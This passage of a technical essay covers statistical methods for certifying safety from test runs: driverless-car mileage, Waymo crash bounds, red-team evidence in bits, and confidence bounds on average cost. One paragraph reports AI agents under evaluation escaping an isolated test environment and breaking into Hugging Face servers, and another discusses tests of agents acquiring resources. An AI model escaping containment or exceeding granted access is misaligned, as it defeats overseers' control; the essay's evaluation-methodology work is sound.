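Road safety shows what happens to these calculations when the tolerated rate is tiny. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a run and each death as a violation, the clean-record formula gives

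n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death, at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, the same formula gives only 3.9 million miles.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum that assumes no deaths. One death raises it to about 435 million. RAND estimates that it takes 5 billion miles to show that a fleet's fatality rate is 20% below the human rate, and even then a fleet that really is 20% safer has only about an even chance of passing.

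*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND's model, along with those from Mobileye and Volvo, for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash numbers. RAND did use it for its larger figures, though at 5 billion miles the expected number of deaths is above 40 and the approximation is reasonable. The 275 million figure comes from the exact binomial formula, so the criticism doesn't apply to it. According to the blog Driverless Future, RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This is a fair point, because deaths in the same crash are not independent. On the blog's figures, the correction lowers the human rate by about 8% and raises the required distance to roughly 300 million miles.

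When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had passed 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, ten years later. If nobody had died in any crash over that distance, the upper bound would be 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles. That is just above the human figure of 1.09, so the distance is still slightly too short for RAND's easiest test.

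Waymo's headline crash totals do not show whether its record is free of deaths, because its published categories group deaths with serious injuries. RAND's benchmark is also a poor match, since it covers every kind of vehicle on every American road, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in a few cities.

The same miles are easily enough to support a claim about serious injuries. Over 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo counted 47 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had on comparable streets. This is a 94% reduction, or about 3 crashes where one would expect 50. For such counts, Waymo uses exact intervals based on the Poisson distribution, the limit of the binomial when trials are very many and violations very rare. For 3 crashes, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 7.75, or 0.035 crashes per million miles, which is about 85% below the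 human benchmark of 0.23.

That margin leaves room for substantial error in the data. Some error is likely, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it can't obtain the report in time. The miles also come from many versions of the software, as Bryan Reimer of MIT notes in Sataua's article, so the bound describes an average over past versions rather than the version now on the road.

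A low crash rate also doesn't rule out other kinds of violation. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so these incidents would not add to a count of injury crashes.

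## Why a rejection can be reliable where an acceptance is not

Waymo's record illustrates that evidence of danger is often easier to get than evidence of safety. This difference holds, within limits, for a single policy that is fixed before the test and judged on fresh runs. Missing actions in logged data and selection among many candidates create further difficulties.

### Where the two verdicts are equally reliable

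Suppose a client allows a robot to call for human help in at most half of its rounds, and the verifier watches 200 independent rounds with δ = 0.05. Using the exact binomial method, the verifier accepts the robot if it calls 87 times or fewer and rejects it if it calls 113 times or more. A robot exactly at the limit has a 3.8% chance of being accepted and the same chance of being rejected. The verifier accepts a robot that calls in 40% of rounds 86% of the time, and rejects one that calls in 60% of rounds 86% of the time. Counting the rounds without a call would give the same numbers with the verdicts swapped, so neither verdict can be more reliable than the other.

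The three-verdict rule holds the probabilities of false acceptance and false rejection to at most δ each, whether the limit is 50% or 0.1%. Any reason to trust rejections more than acceptances must therefore come from something other than the error level.

### One violation against "never"

Some safety rules allow no violations, such as a rule that the robot never enters a railway crossing while the barrier is down. A single recorded violation refutes the claim that a policy keeps this rule, but no number of rounds without a violation proves the claim, because the next round could contain one.

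Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, describe this asymmetry in terms of mathematical logic. A Σ1 statement claims that some case passes a check that a computer can finish, for example that some input makes a program break a rule. One such case proves it. A Π1 statement claims that every case passes such a check, for example that no input makes the program break the rule, and only a proof covering all cases can establish it. Under mild assumptions about what counts as a violation, they also prove that for any computable method of choosing inputs and deciding when to stop, there are infinitely many unsafe programs on which the tester stops without finding a violation.

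Their example is a July 2026 breach in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together weaknesses that no test had covered.

Kang and Kim treat assurance as all or nothing, so for them 3,000 clean runs leave a system no more assured than three. That is right for the claim that a system never commits a violation, but of little use for the claim that it does so in at most one round in a thousand. A single violation does not refute the second claim, and a long clean record can be strong evidence for it.

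A verifier that can examine the policy itself and a model of its surroundings can sometimes prove that the policy will never break the rule. In *VESPA*, 53 of 60 attempts produced a policy with a proof of safety for a whole region of starting states. This kind of verifier reverses the asymmetry, because a "safe" verdict comes with a proof while an "unsafe" verdict may be wrong. An actual run that breaks the rule is therefore valuable confirmation of an "unsafe" verdict.

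Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that no algorithm can predict, for every AI agent that writes and runs its own programs, whether the agent will run a dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, the question is computable but generally intractable.

Many everyday checks are one-sided in the same way, because they test conditions that a correct answer must meet but a wrong answer may meet too. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures how often such checks catch wrong answers from language models. A program that fails a public test is certainly wrong, but one that passes every test may also be wrong. Public tests caught 82–91% of wrong programs, and constraint checks caught 35–56% of wrong answers to logic puzzles. A language model that checked answers to olympiad problems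 was nearly always right when it called an answer wrong, but it caught only 9–13% of the wrong ones, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

### Rare violations

Rejection can also be much cheaper than acceptance when the limit is above zero but small. Let the limit be b = 0.1% and δ = 5%. A verifier can reject on a single violation if a policy exactly at the limit would be unlikely to show even one:

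Suppose a policy counts as safe if its probability of failure per run is at most b = 0.001, and a test rejects it if any of n independent runs fails. The test then rejects a safe policy with probability at most 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. To keep this bound at or below δ = 0.05, we need n ≤ ln(1 − δ) / ln(1 − b) = ln 0.95 / ln 0.999 = 51.3, so the test can use at most 51 runs.

One violation within 51 runs is therefore enough. For acceptance, the clean-record formula gives ln δ / ln(1 − b) = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, or 2,995 clean runs. Apart from rounding, the ratio between the two numbers is ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58, whatever the limit:

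| Limit | Longest test in which one violation is enough to reject | Clean runs needed to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 149 |
| 1% | 5 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 51 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 512 | 29,956 |

The verifier has to fix the 51 runs in advance, either as the whole test or as the first part of a longer one. In a test of 2,995 runs, a policy at the limit has about three violations on average, so a single violation in that test prevents acceptance but isn't evidence that the policy exceeds the limit. A verifier who judges by the total count needs seven violations to reject. A verifier who kept adding runs until the first violation and then rejected would eventually reject every policy with a violation rate above zero.

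The table gives the smallest tests that can produce each verdict, but the short ones often fail to produce it. A policy with a violation rate of 1%, ten times the 0.1% limit, has only a 40% chance of showing a violation in 51 runs. A fairer comparison uses tests with at least an 80% chance of reaching the right verdict. Rejecting the 1% policy then takes about 300 runs, in which the verifier needs to see two violations. Accepting a policy with a violation rate of a tenth of the limit takes about 4,700 runs, with one violation allowed. Acceptance therefore takes about 16 times as many runs as rejection, instead of 58 times as many.

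Rejecting a policy takes few runs only if the policy exceeds the limit by a wide margin. Close to the limit, rejection no longer takes fewer runs than acceptance. By the planning formula for large tests, rejecting a policy that is 20% over the limit takes about 165,000 runs, and accepting one that is 20% under takes about 144,000. A policy can have ten or a hundred times as many violations as a small limit allows, but even a policy with no violations is only slightly below the limit.

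### Evidence in bits

Kaur compares clean records with failures by how far each should shift belief between two hypotheses about an AI model, that its rate of harmful answers is p or that it is p/2. Kaur chose p/2 because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a test result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the evidence in bits, and each bit doubles or halves the odds.

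A harmful answer is twice as likely if the rate of harmful answers is p than if it is p/2, so it provides one bit of evidence for the higher rate, whatever p is. A harmless answer provides log₂[(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)] bits of evidence for the lower rate, or about 0.72p when p is small. One harmful answer cancels about 1,386 harmless ones at p = 0.1% and about 138 at p = 1%. At p = 2/3, it cancels only one, because a harmless answer also provides one bit.

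The table gives Kaur's results for a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. Kaur lists only the sizes, and the formula supplies the directions:

| Higher rate p | No harmful answer | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.779 bits for the lower rate | 2.772 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 1.882 bits for the lower rate | 0.879 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.375 bits for the lower rate | 0.625 bits for the higher rate |
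| 0.01% | 0.038 bits for the lower rate | 0.963 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits for the lower rate | 0.996 bits for the higher rate |

A clean record and a record with one harmful answer are equally strong evidence when 520 harmless answers together provide half a bit. In the second record, the harmful answer provides one bit for the higher rate and the harmless answers provide about half a bit against it, which leaves half a bit. This happens at p ≈ ln 2 / 520, or 0.133%, which Kaur calls the crossing rate. Below this rate, the record with one harmful answer is stronger evidence, and above it the clean record is. The crossing rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with 100,000 prompts it is about 0.0007%.

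Kaur notes that at p = 1%, a clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This reversal is less striking than it sounds, because in the top two rows both results favour the safer hypothesis. A model with a harm rate of 1% would give 5.2 harmful answers in 520 on average, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate. Only when p is between 0.133% and about 0.27% does a single failure count against the model while a clean record counts more strongly in its favour. At p = 0.2%, for example, a clean record gives 0.75 bits of evidence for the lower rate, and one failure gives 0.25 bits for the higher one.

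A single failure is also weak evidence in this comparison. It provides at most one bit in favor of the higher rate, because the two hypothesized rates differ only by a factor of two. If the safer hypothesis were a hundredth of p instead of half, one failure could provide up to 6.6 bits.

Kaur then audits eight test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to supply the 299 clean answers required for a 1% limit, but none can supply the 2,995 required for a 0.1% limit. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would complete AdvBench without a harmful answer 59.4% of the time, and the 313 prompts of another suite, StrongREJECT, 73.1% of the time. Telling two models apart is harder still. If one has a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, the suites have between a 14.9% and a 59.3% chance of detecting the difference.

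The audit takes only the number of items from each suite and assumes the harm rates. Two of the suites do not count harmful answers, because XSTest is used here to measure needless refusals and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit therefore shows what tests of these sizes could establish, but little about the quality of any one suite.

### Making a clean record worth more

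A harmless answer is weak evidence of safety because even a dangerous model gives harmless answers to most prompts. A pass is more informative if a dangerous model would probably have failed. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a skilled attacker's campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, as much as harmless answers to about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the attacker also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five unsuccessful campaigns would provide only 2.92 bits. To measure the success rate against dangerous models, a laboratory has to run the same campaign on a model it knows to be dangerous, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratories report the result.

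Splitting a task into steps can also strengthen a clean record, but it requires more assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task, such as acquiring resources for itself. In one example, the tester starts the agent ten times at the beginning of each of four steps, and the agent fails all forty times. At 97.5% confidence, this record still allows a success rate of about 8.8% on every step. The probability of four successes in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%.

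The implications for use depend on what happens after a failure. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, then by their formula its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same forty failures support that bound for only ten attempts. The tester can't tell from those failures which case applies in use, or whether the steps are as hard there as they were in the test. If the agent had completed the whole task during the test, the tester would have known that it can, without assuming anything about either.

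### What each mistake costs

A company that wrongly rejects a robot loses time and can test it again, but if it wrongly accepts one, pedestrians are in danger until somebody notices. Kang and Kim draw a similar contrast between mathematics and security. A failed search for a proof wastes only the effort, because nobody concludes from it that no proof exists. But a defender who finds no weakness in a system then relies on that system.

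Such losses are a reason to ask for stronger evidence before accepting, but they do not make a rejection more likely to be correct. Kaur uses them to calculate a sample size. Let L be the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. To justify acceptance, a clean record has to reduce those odds by a factor of at least L × O. With L = 100 and even odds, the factor is 100. This requires 915 clean answers if an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1% and a safe one 0.5%, and 9,204 if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

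A false rejection isn't always less harmful than a false acceptance. If the robot would replace delivery vans that injure more people than it does, wrongly withholding approval leads to more injuries each month.

### Why δ does not limit the share of wrong certificates

As with the earlier pool of 200 robot policies, the share of wrong certificates depends on which policies people submit. Suppose 100 developers each submit one policy to the 200-round test with a limit of 5%, and 95 of the policies have a violation rate just over the limit while the other 5 have a rate of 2.5%. The test has δ = 5% and a power of 44% for these safe policies. On average,

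- 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 unsafe policies pass
- 5 × 0.44 = 2.2 safe policies pass

About two thirds of the certificates (4.75 out of 6.95) are therefore wrong. The share is still 53% with the exact test's actual false-acceptance rate of 2.6%.

Larger tests do not always make an acceptance more reliable. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) shows that if undeserving candidates pass at a fixed rate δ, the share of passing candidates that deserve to pass cannot exceed π / (π + δ(1 − π)), where π is the share of all candidates that deserve to pass. When π and δ are both 5%, this ceiling is 51.3%, even if every deserving candidate passes. The paper is about published research, where a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing however large the study is.

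Among policies, the ceiling applies only to those right at the limit. If the 95 unsafe policies had a violation rate of 6%, only 0.6% of them would pass the 200-round test, and about 22% of the certificates would be wrong. With 2,000 rounds, almost no certificates would be wrong. Policies barely over the limit can still pass a test of any size, but they do little more harm than the limit allows. To make 95% of certificates correct even in the original pool, the verifier would need power at least 361 times δ, so δ could be no higher than 0.28%.

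A verifier who doesn't know what share of submissions are unsafe can still bound the share of certificates that are wrong. On average, at most a fraction δ of all submissions are both unsafe and certified, so the share of wrong certificates is at most δ divided by the share of submissions that pass. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 71% if 7% of submissions pass and 10% if half pass.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, measured how far the two rates can diverge. They certify the data for training a policy, not the policy itself. Their method uses 200 labelled runs to choose a subset of recorded runs, and certifies that at most 25% of the subset is unsafe, with δ = 10%. They repeated the procedure on 6,000 fresh samples of labelled runs for each simulated task:

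| Task | Samples that led to a certificate | Samples that led to a wrong certificate | Wrong share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Ant | under 1% | 0.4% | 100% |

The method stayed well within its 10% error level on every task, but on Ant it issued only 25 certificates, and all 25 were wrong. When a procedure rarely certifies anything on a task, the few certificates it issues tend to come from unusually lucky samples.

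*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) reports the same effect in software that checks surgical videos for the "critical view of safety", the clear view of the anatomy that surgeons want before cutting during gallbladder removal. Only 21% of the videos showed a sufficient view. A certified rule reduced false confirmations from 8.3 to 2.3 per 100 videos, but it also reduced total confirmations from 18 to 5, so about half of them were still wrong. The researchers also tried to certify the share of wrong confirmations directly, but no threshold could meet even a 30% limit.

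Rejections have the same weakness when most candidates are good. If 95 policies sit just under the 5% limit and 5 have a violation rate of 10%, the 200-round test rejects about 4 of the 95 safe policies and about 4 of the 5 unsafe ones, so about half of its rejections are wrong.

To say how probable it is that a particular policy is safe, a verifier needs a prior, a starting judgement of how likely each violation rate is. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, points out that the amount of testing a car needs depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice, requires less driving than a flat prior, but it puts more weight on rates near zero. At the 0.1% limit it would cut the 2,995 clean runs to about 1,920 without adding any evidence about the policy.

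### What a missing certificate tells

A missing certificate is stronger evidence that a policy is unsafe when the test has more power. In the 200-round test with δ = 5% and 44% power, about 95% of policies just over the limit fail to get a certificate, but so do 56% of the safe ones. A missing certificate is therefore only 1.7 times as likely for these unsafe policies as for the safe ones, which is about 0.8 bits of evidence. With 95% power, it would be 19 times as likely, or 4.2 bits.

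In Haroon and Fleming's main experiment, the trained policies kept their average cost within the limit on 12 of 15 tasks, but the method certified the training data on only 4. One reason is that the certificate counts a run with a cost of 26 against a limit of 25 as fully unsafe, whereas a policy's average cost can stay within the limit despite such a run. They also tested the finished policies directly, using 2,000 runs for each. On the CarButton2 task, the average cost was 18.4 and all five trained versions averaged within the limit of 25, but the task got no certificate because the upper bound for the worst version was 26.1. The bound was loose partly because it had to allow for a cost of up to 1,000 in any run.

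Stricter methods make fewer false acceptances because they accept fewer policies overall, safe ones included. When Haroon and Fleming certified the average cost of the training data instead of the share of unsafe runs, they recorded no false certificates, but only one task received any certificates, in 5–8% of samples. If a verifier refuses every policy, its refusals give no evidence about whether a policy is safe, because it refuses safe and unsafe policies alike.

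Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues exclude such a verifier by definition. Their verifier must eventually certify an agent that never succeeds at any step, but it may leave every other agent "unresolved". A client can also require it to accept agents with a chosen violation rate, such as half the limit, at least 80% of the time.

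## Bounding average cost and return

A verifier can count violations when each run either breaks the rule or doesn't, but when the limit applies to average cost, it has to use the size of each run's cost to bound the average. Suppose an episode can cost from 0 to B = 1,000 and the limit is b = 25. The verifier observes 100 independent runs with an average cost C̄ of 15 and a standard deviation s of 10, and uses δ = 5%. The observed average is 10 below the limit, but whether the policy can be certified depends mainly on B.

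### Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein

Hoeffding's bound for counts extends to costs between 0 and B if its margin is multiplied by B:

U = C̄ + B √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs n and, as with counts, does not depend on the spread of the data. With 100 runs, the margin is 1,000 × √(3.00/200), or about 122, so U is 137. Reducing the margin to 10 takes 14,979 runs.

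GS and colleagues tested a simulated car whose average cost over 10,000 runs was 28.9. The Hoeffding margin was 15 points, as it was at all nine noise settings, so the bounds are 13.9 and 43.9. A limit of 25 lies between them, so the result is inconclusive.

A bound that uses the spread can do much better. If the verifier knew the true variance V, Bennett's inequality would give a margin of √(2V ln(1/δ)/n) + B ln(1/δ)/(3n), which is about 12 in the example. In practice the variance is unknown too. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced it with the sample variance s²:

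U = C̄ + s √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) + 7B ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The middle term is the ordinary sampling error, which is small when the runs have similar costs. The last term, the range term, covers large costs that the sample may have missed. Its factor of 7/3 is the sum of 1/3 from Bennett's inequality and 2 to allow for the chance that the sample variance is too low. The logarithm contains 2/δ because the proof splits the error level δ between the bounds on the variance and the average.

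With 100 runs, the middle term is 2.7 and the range term is 86.9, so nearly all of the margin of about 90 comes from the range term. But the range term shrinks as 1/n, which is faster than 1/√n. With 2,000 runs and the same average and spread, the two terms are 0.6 and 4.3, so U is 19.9 and the verifier accepts. Hoeffding's bound is still 42 with 2,000 runs.

To get a lower bound, the verifier subtracts the same margin. If the costs of the simulated car had a standard deviation of 50, the empirical Bernstein lower bound would be about 26 at the same error level. The 10,000 runs would then be enough to reject the policy.

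### Betting against a high average

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) derives bounds from an imaginary game. For each possible average m, a bettor starts with £1 and bets that the true average is lower. If the bettor makes a lot of money, the verifier can rule out m.

In the simplest version, the bettor stakes everything on every run, and a run with cost C multiplies the capital by (B − C)/(B − m). If the true average is m, this factor averages exactly 1, so the game is fair. If the true average is higher, the bettor tends to lose. In both cases the expected capital after n independent runs is at most £1. By Markov's inequality, it then reaches £20 with probability at most 1/20, which is δ. The verifier rules out every m at which the capital reaches 1/δ, and the bound is the value at which it gets there exactly:

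U = B − δ^(1/n) × G,

where G is the geometric mean of the amounts B − C over the recorded runs. In a spreadsheet with the costs in column A, this is 1000 − 0.05^(1/100) * GEOMEAN(1000 − A1:A100).

In the example, G is about 985 and U is 44.1. For m = 44.1, a run with cost 15 multiplies the capital by 985/955.9, a gain of about 3%, and 100 such runs turn £1 into £20.

| Method | U after 100 runs | U after 2,000 runs | Runs needed to certify |
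|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 137 | 42.4 | 14,979 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 105 | 19.9 | 946 |
| Betting, full stake | 44 | 16.5 | about 295 |

The last column assumes that the average and standard deviation stay at 15 and 10.

*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals are special cases of betting. Hoeffding's corresponds to a bettor whose wealth is reduced on every run by a deduction based on the largest variance the range allows. Direct betting omits this deduction and doesn't need a separate estimate of the variance.

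If the bettor stakes everything, a single run with a cost of 1,000 wipes out the capital in every game, and U becomes 1,000. Practical schemes therefore stake only a fraction, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adjust from run to run using the costs seen so far. The bettor must choose each stake before seeing the next cost. Under that condition, the bound can also remain valid when a verifier stops early.

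For return, the verifier needs a lower bound. If no return can fall below A, the full-stake version is

L = A + δ^(1/n) × (geometric mean of R − A over the runs).

The simulated car had an average return of 23.4 and a Hoeffding lower bound of −277, about as loose as the goal-reaching robot's. If the car's returns could range from −10,000 to 10,000 but varied by only a few tens, this formula would give a lower bound of about 19 from the same runs.

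### Gaffke's bound

A bound that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 is at least as tight as the betting bound when the runs are independent. Gaffke couldn't prove that his bound was valid for every sample size. *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Vlassis and Thomas, 2026) proves that it is.

To compute the upper bound U on average cost, the verifier adds one imaginary run with the largest possible cost to the n recorded runs. It then gives each of the n + 1 runs a random weight equal to −ln(u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1, and computes the weighted average cost. It repeats this many times with new weights and sets U so that a fraction 1 − δ of the averages fall below it. For the lower bound L on average return, the imaginary run has the lowest possible return, and L is set so that a fraction δ of the averages fall below it.

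Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, prove that this bound is never looser than the one from betting with the best fixed stake, even one chosen in hindsight. When every run scores 0 or 1, it equals the Clopper–Pearson bound, so it extends that exact method from counts to magnitudes. In the example, it gives the same 44.1 as the full-stake bet, provided no recorded run had a cost above 44.1.

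Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compared 95% intervals on small samples whose values could be 0, ½ or 1. He calculated how often each interval contains the true mean for 3,321 different mixtures of the three values. With 30 observations the results were:

| Interval | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 95.4% | 0.268 |
| Betting | 94.6% | 0.323 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1% | 0.470 |
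| Empirical Bernstein | 100% | 0.847 |
| Student's t | 31.4% | 0.251 |

The betting figure is slightly below 95% only because Abraham computed it approximately. The empirical Bernstein interval is the widest because its range term is still large after 30 observations. It becomes narrower than Hoeffding's when there are many runs and their spread is small compared with the range.

Gaffke's guarantee requires independent results. According to *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026), it fails when earlier results can affect later ones but the expected value of the next result stays the same. Betting bounds remain valid in that case. A verifier can use Gaffke's bound if the simulator can be reset between runs, but has more reason to use a betting bound when testing a single robot on the same street all day.

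### Why a certificate needs the largest possible cost

All these upper bounds contain B, and no better formula can remove it. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) cites a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage. If a test of an average must be valid for every distribution with a finite mean, its power is at most δ. With δ = 5%, such a test would certify even a perfectly safe policy at most 5% of the time.

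A tiny probability of an enormous cost can greatly raise a policy's average cost yet rarely appear in test data. Suppose one policy costs 15 in every run, and a second does the same except that each run has a one-in-a-million chance of costing a billion. The second policy's average is about 1,015, but any test of practical size will almost always produce identical records for the two. If a verifier accepts the second policy at most 5% of the time, its acceptance rate for the first can therefore be at most slightly above 5%.

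Knowing B lets us bound how much such a rare event can add to the average. Suppose a policy costs 15 in most runs and 1,000 in the rest. Its average exceeds the limit of 25 if slightly more than 1% of its runs are expensive. At that rate, the chance of seeing no expensive run is about 36% in 100 runs, and it falls below 5% only at 294 runs. So no valid method can certify the limit from fewer than 294 runs that all cost 15. The betting bound needs exactly 294 such runs, the fewest possible.

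The number of runs rises almost in proportion to the range:

| Largest possible cost | Runs at a cost of 15 needed to certify a limit of 25 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 294 |
| 10,000 | 2,990 |

Rejecting a policy doesn't require knowing the worst possible cost, because costs can't be negative. If the average is at most 25, Markov's inequality limits the share of runs that cost 40 or more to 25/40, or 62.5%. The probability that seven independent runs all cost at least 40 is then at most 0.625⁷, or 3.7%, so the verifier can reject the policy after seven such runs. This adds to the asymmetry between the verdicts that comes from the rarity of violations.

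The verifier has to set B from the task, not from the largest cost in the sample. A task of 1,000 steps with a penalty of at most 1 per step gives a B of 1,000. If the largest of the 100 recorded costs were 40 and the verifier set B to 40, Hoeffding's bound would be 19.9 and the policy would pass. A policy that costs 1,000 in slightly more than 1% of runs could pass the same way if the sample missed those runs.

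### Truncating large values

Analysts often cap extreme values so that a few of them don't dominate an average. Replacing each cost C with min(C, c), where c is the cap, never raises the average. A lower bound on the capped average is therefore also a lower bound on the true average, but an upper bound on the capped average may be below the true average.

Suppose a policy costs 15 in 98% of runs and 1,000 in the other 2%, so its average cost is 34.7. Capping each run's cost at 50 lowers the average to 15.7. After 1,000 typical runs, Hoeffding's bound with a range of 50 gives about 17.6. The verifier therefore certifies a policy whose true average is well over the limit of 25, and more runs would make this mistake more likely.

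The same cap can raise the lower bound enough to reject a policy. If 95 runs cost 40 each and five cost 1,000 each, the average is 88 and Hoeffding's lower bound is below zero. With each run's cost capped at 50, the average is 40.5, the margin is 6.1 and the lower bound is 34.4, which is enough to reject.

The same reasoning applies to return with the verdicts exchanged:

| Verdict | Bound | What the verifier must know | Safe to cap |
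|---|---|---|---|
| Cost is within its limit | upper, on cost | largest possible cost | nothing |
| Cost exceeds its limit | lower, on cost | costs are never negative | high costs |
| Return meets its minimum | lower, on return | lowest possible return | high returns |
| Return misses its minimum | upper, on return | highest possible return | low returns, raised to a floor |

Thomas and colleagues used capping in 2015 to put a lower bound on return. Their data came from other policies, so they had to weight it, and the weights could make a few values enormous. They chose the cap c on one twentieth of the data and computed the bound on the rest. Trying several caps on the same data and keeping the highest lower bound would make the bound more likely to be too high.

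A cap enforced in the real system limits the actual cost, not just the values recorded in the spreadsheet. If the robot shuts down safely once its cost reaches 100, the cost cannot exceed 100, and 24 clean runs can be enough where 294 would otherwise be needed. The shutdown is then part of the policy being certified, so the return has to be measured with it in place.

### Counting the runs over the limit instead

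A verifier who doesn't know B can still count the runs that cost more than 25. If none of the 100 runs does, the exact binomial bound on the share of such runs is 2.95%, whatever the largest possible cost. This count doesn't require numerical costs, only labels that record whether each run went over its limit, such as those Haroon and Fleming use to certify training data.

The share of runs that go over the limit doesn't determine the average cost, though. With a share of 2.95%, the average could be 54 if the expensive runs cost 1,000 each, and far higher if they can cost more. Haroon and Fleming's certificate allows a quarter of the selected runs to go over the limit, so with a limit of 25 and costs up to 1,000, their average could in principle be as high as 269.

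The count is the better choice if the client cares how often something goes wrong. If the harm grows with the cost, the client needs the average, and the verifier has to establish B.

### When an approximate method is defensible

Many published evaluations use Student's t-test or the bootstrap, which rely on neither a range nor a guaranteed bound. The t-test treats the sample average as normally distributed. The bootstrap repeatedly draws samples from the recorded runs, with replacement, and estimates the uncertainty from the spread of their averages.

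Thomas and colleagues compared these methods with their own guaranteed bound, a concentration inequality. They computed 95% lower bounds on the mean of a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 71 and a long upper tail. They varied the sample size from 20 to 2,000 and ran 100,000 trials:

| Method | Share of trials in which the lower bound exceeded the true mean (5% allowed) |
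|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | 0% at every sample size |
| Student's t | below 5% in small samples, approaching 5% in large ones |
| Bootstrap (BCa) | about 5% at every sample size |

BCa is a version of the bootstrap that corrects for bias and skew. In the experiment, it looks like the best choice because its error rate reaches the permitted level without exceeding it, while the guaranteed bound is looser than necessary.

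But the experiment tested a lower bound on data with a long upper tail, which is the favourable case. A sample with several large values overestimates the mean, but those values also increase the measured spread and widen the margin. The effect reverses for an upper bound, as with the normal approximation for low counts, because a sample that misses the large values has both a low average and a small spread. On the same gamma distribution, a standard correction for skewness puts the error of the upper t bound at roughly 8% with 20 observations. So the experiment supports using approximate methods to certify return but not cost.

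Rare large costs cause many more false acceptances than a gamma tail does. The earlier policy that costs 15 in most runs and 1,000 in slightly more than 1% of them has an average cost just over the limit of 25. At a nominal error level of 5%, the t-test accepts it about 36% of the time with 100 runs, 20% with 294 and 9% with 2,000. The bootstrap only reuses recorded costs, so if every recorded run cost 25 or less, no bootstrap average can exceed 25 and the policy always passes.

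The 31.4% in Abraham's comparison has the same cause. It equals the chance that a value with a probability of 1/80 appears at least once in 30 observations. When it doesn't appear, all the observations are the same, so the t interval has zero width. A rarer value would lower the coverage further.

Thomas and colleagues call a procedure "semi-safe" if its safety depends on one false but reasonable assumption. They argue that assuming a normally distributed average may matter less than assuming that the environment behaves as modelled and doesn't change. That is a fair defence of using a t-test for a lower bound on return when there are many runs and no rare disasters. A t-test is also reasonable for planning a study or dropping weak candidates before the real test. To certify a bound on cost, a verifier should use a t-test only with separate grounds, such as a physical cap, for believing that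 no single run can have a much higher cost than those already recorded.

Guaranteed bounds are also no longer slow to compute, or much wider than the normal approximation in large samples. Abraham's free packages for Python and R compute Gaffke's interval in under a millisecond, and Ming and colleagues prove that the interval's width approaches that of the normal approximation as the number of runs grows. With 2,000 runs in the worked example, the normal approximation gives an upper bound of 15.4 and the betting bound gives 16.5, and both certify the policy.

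## Using data logged by another policy

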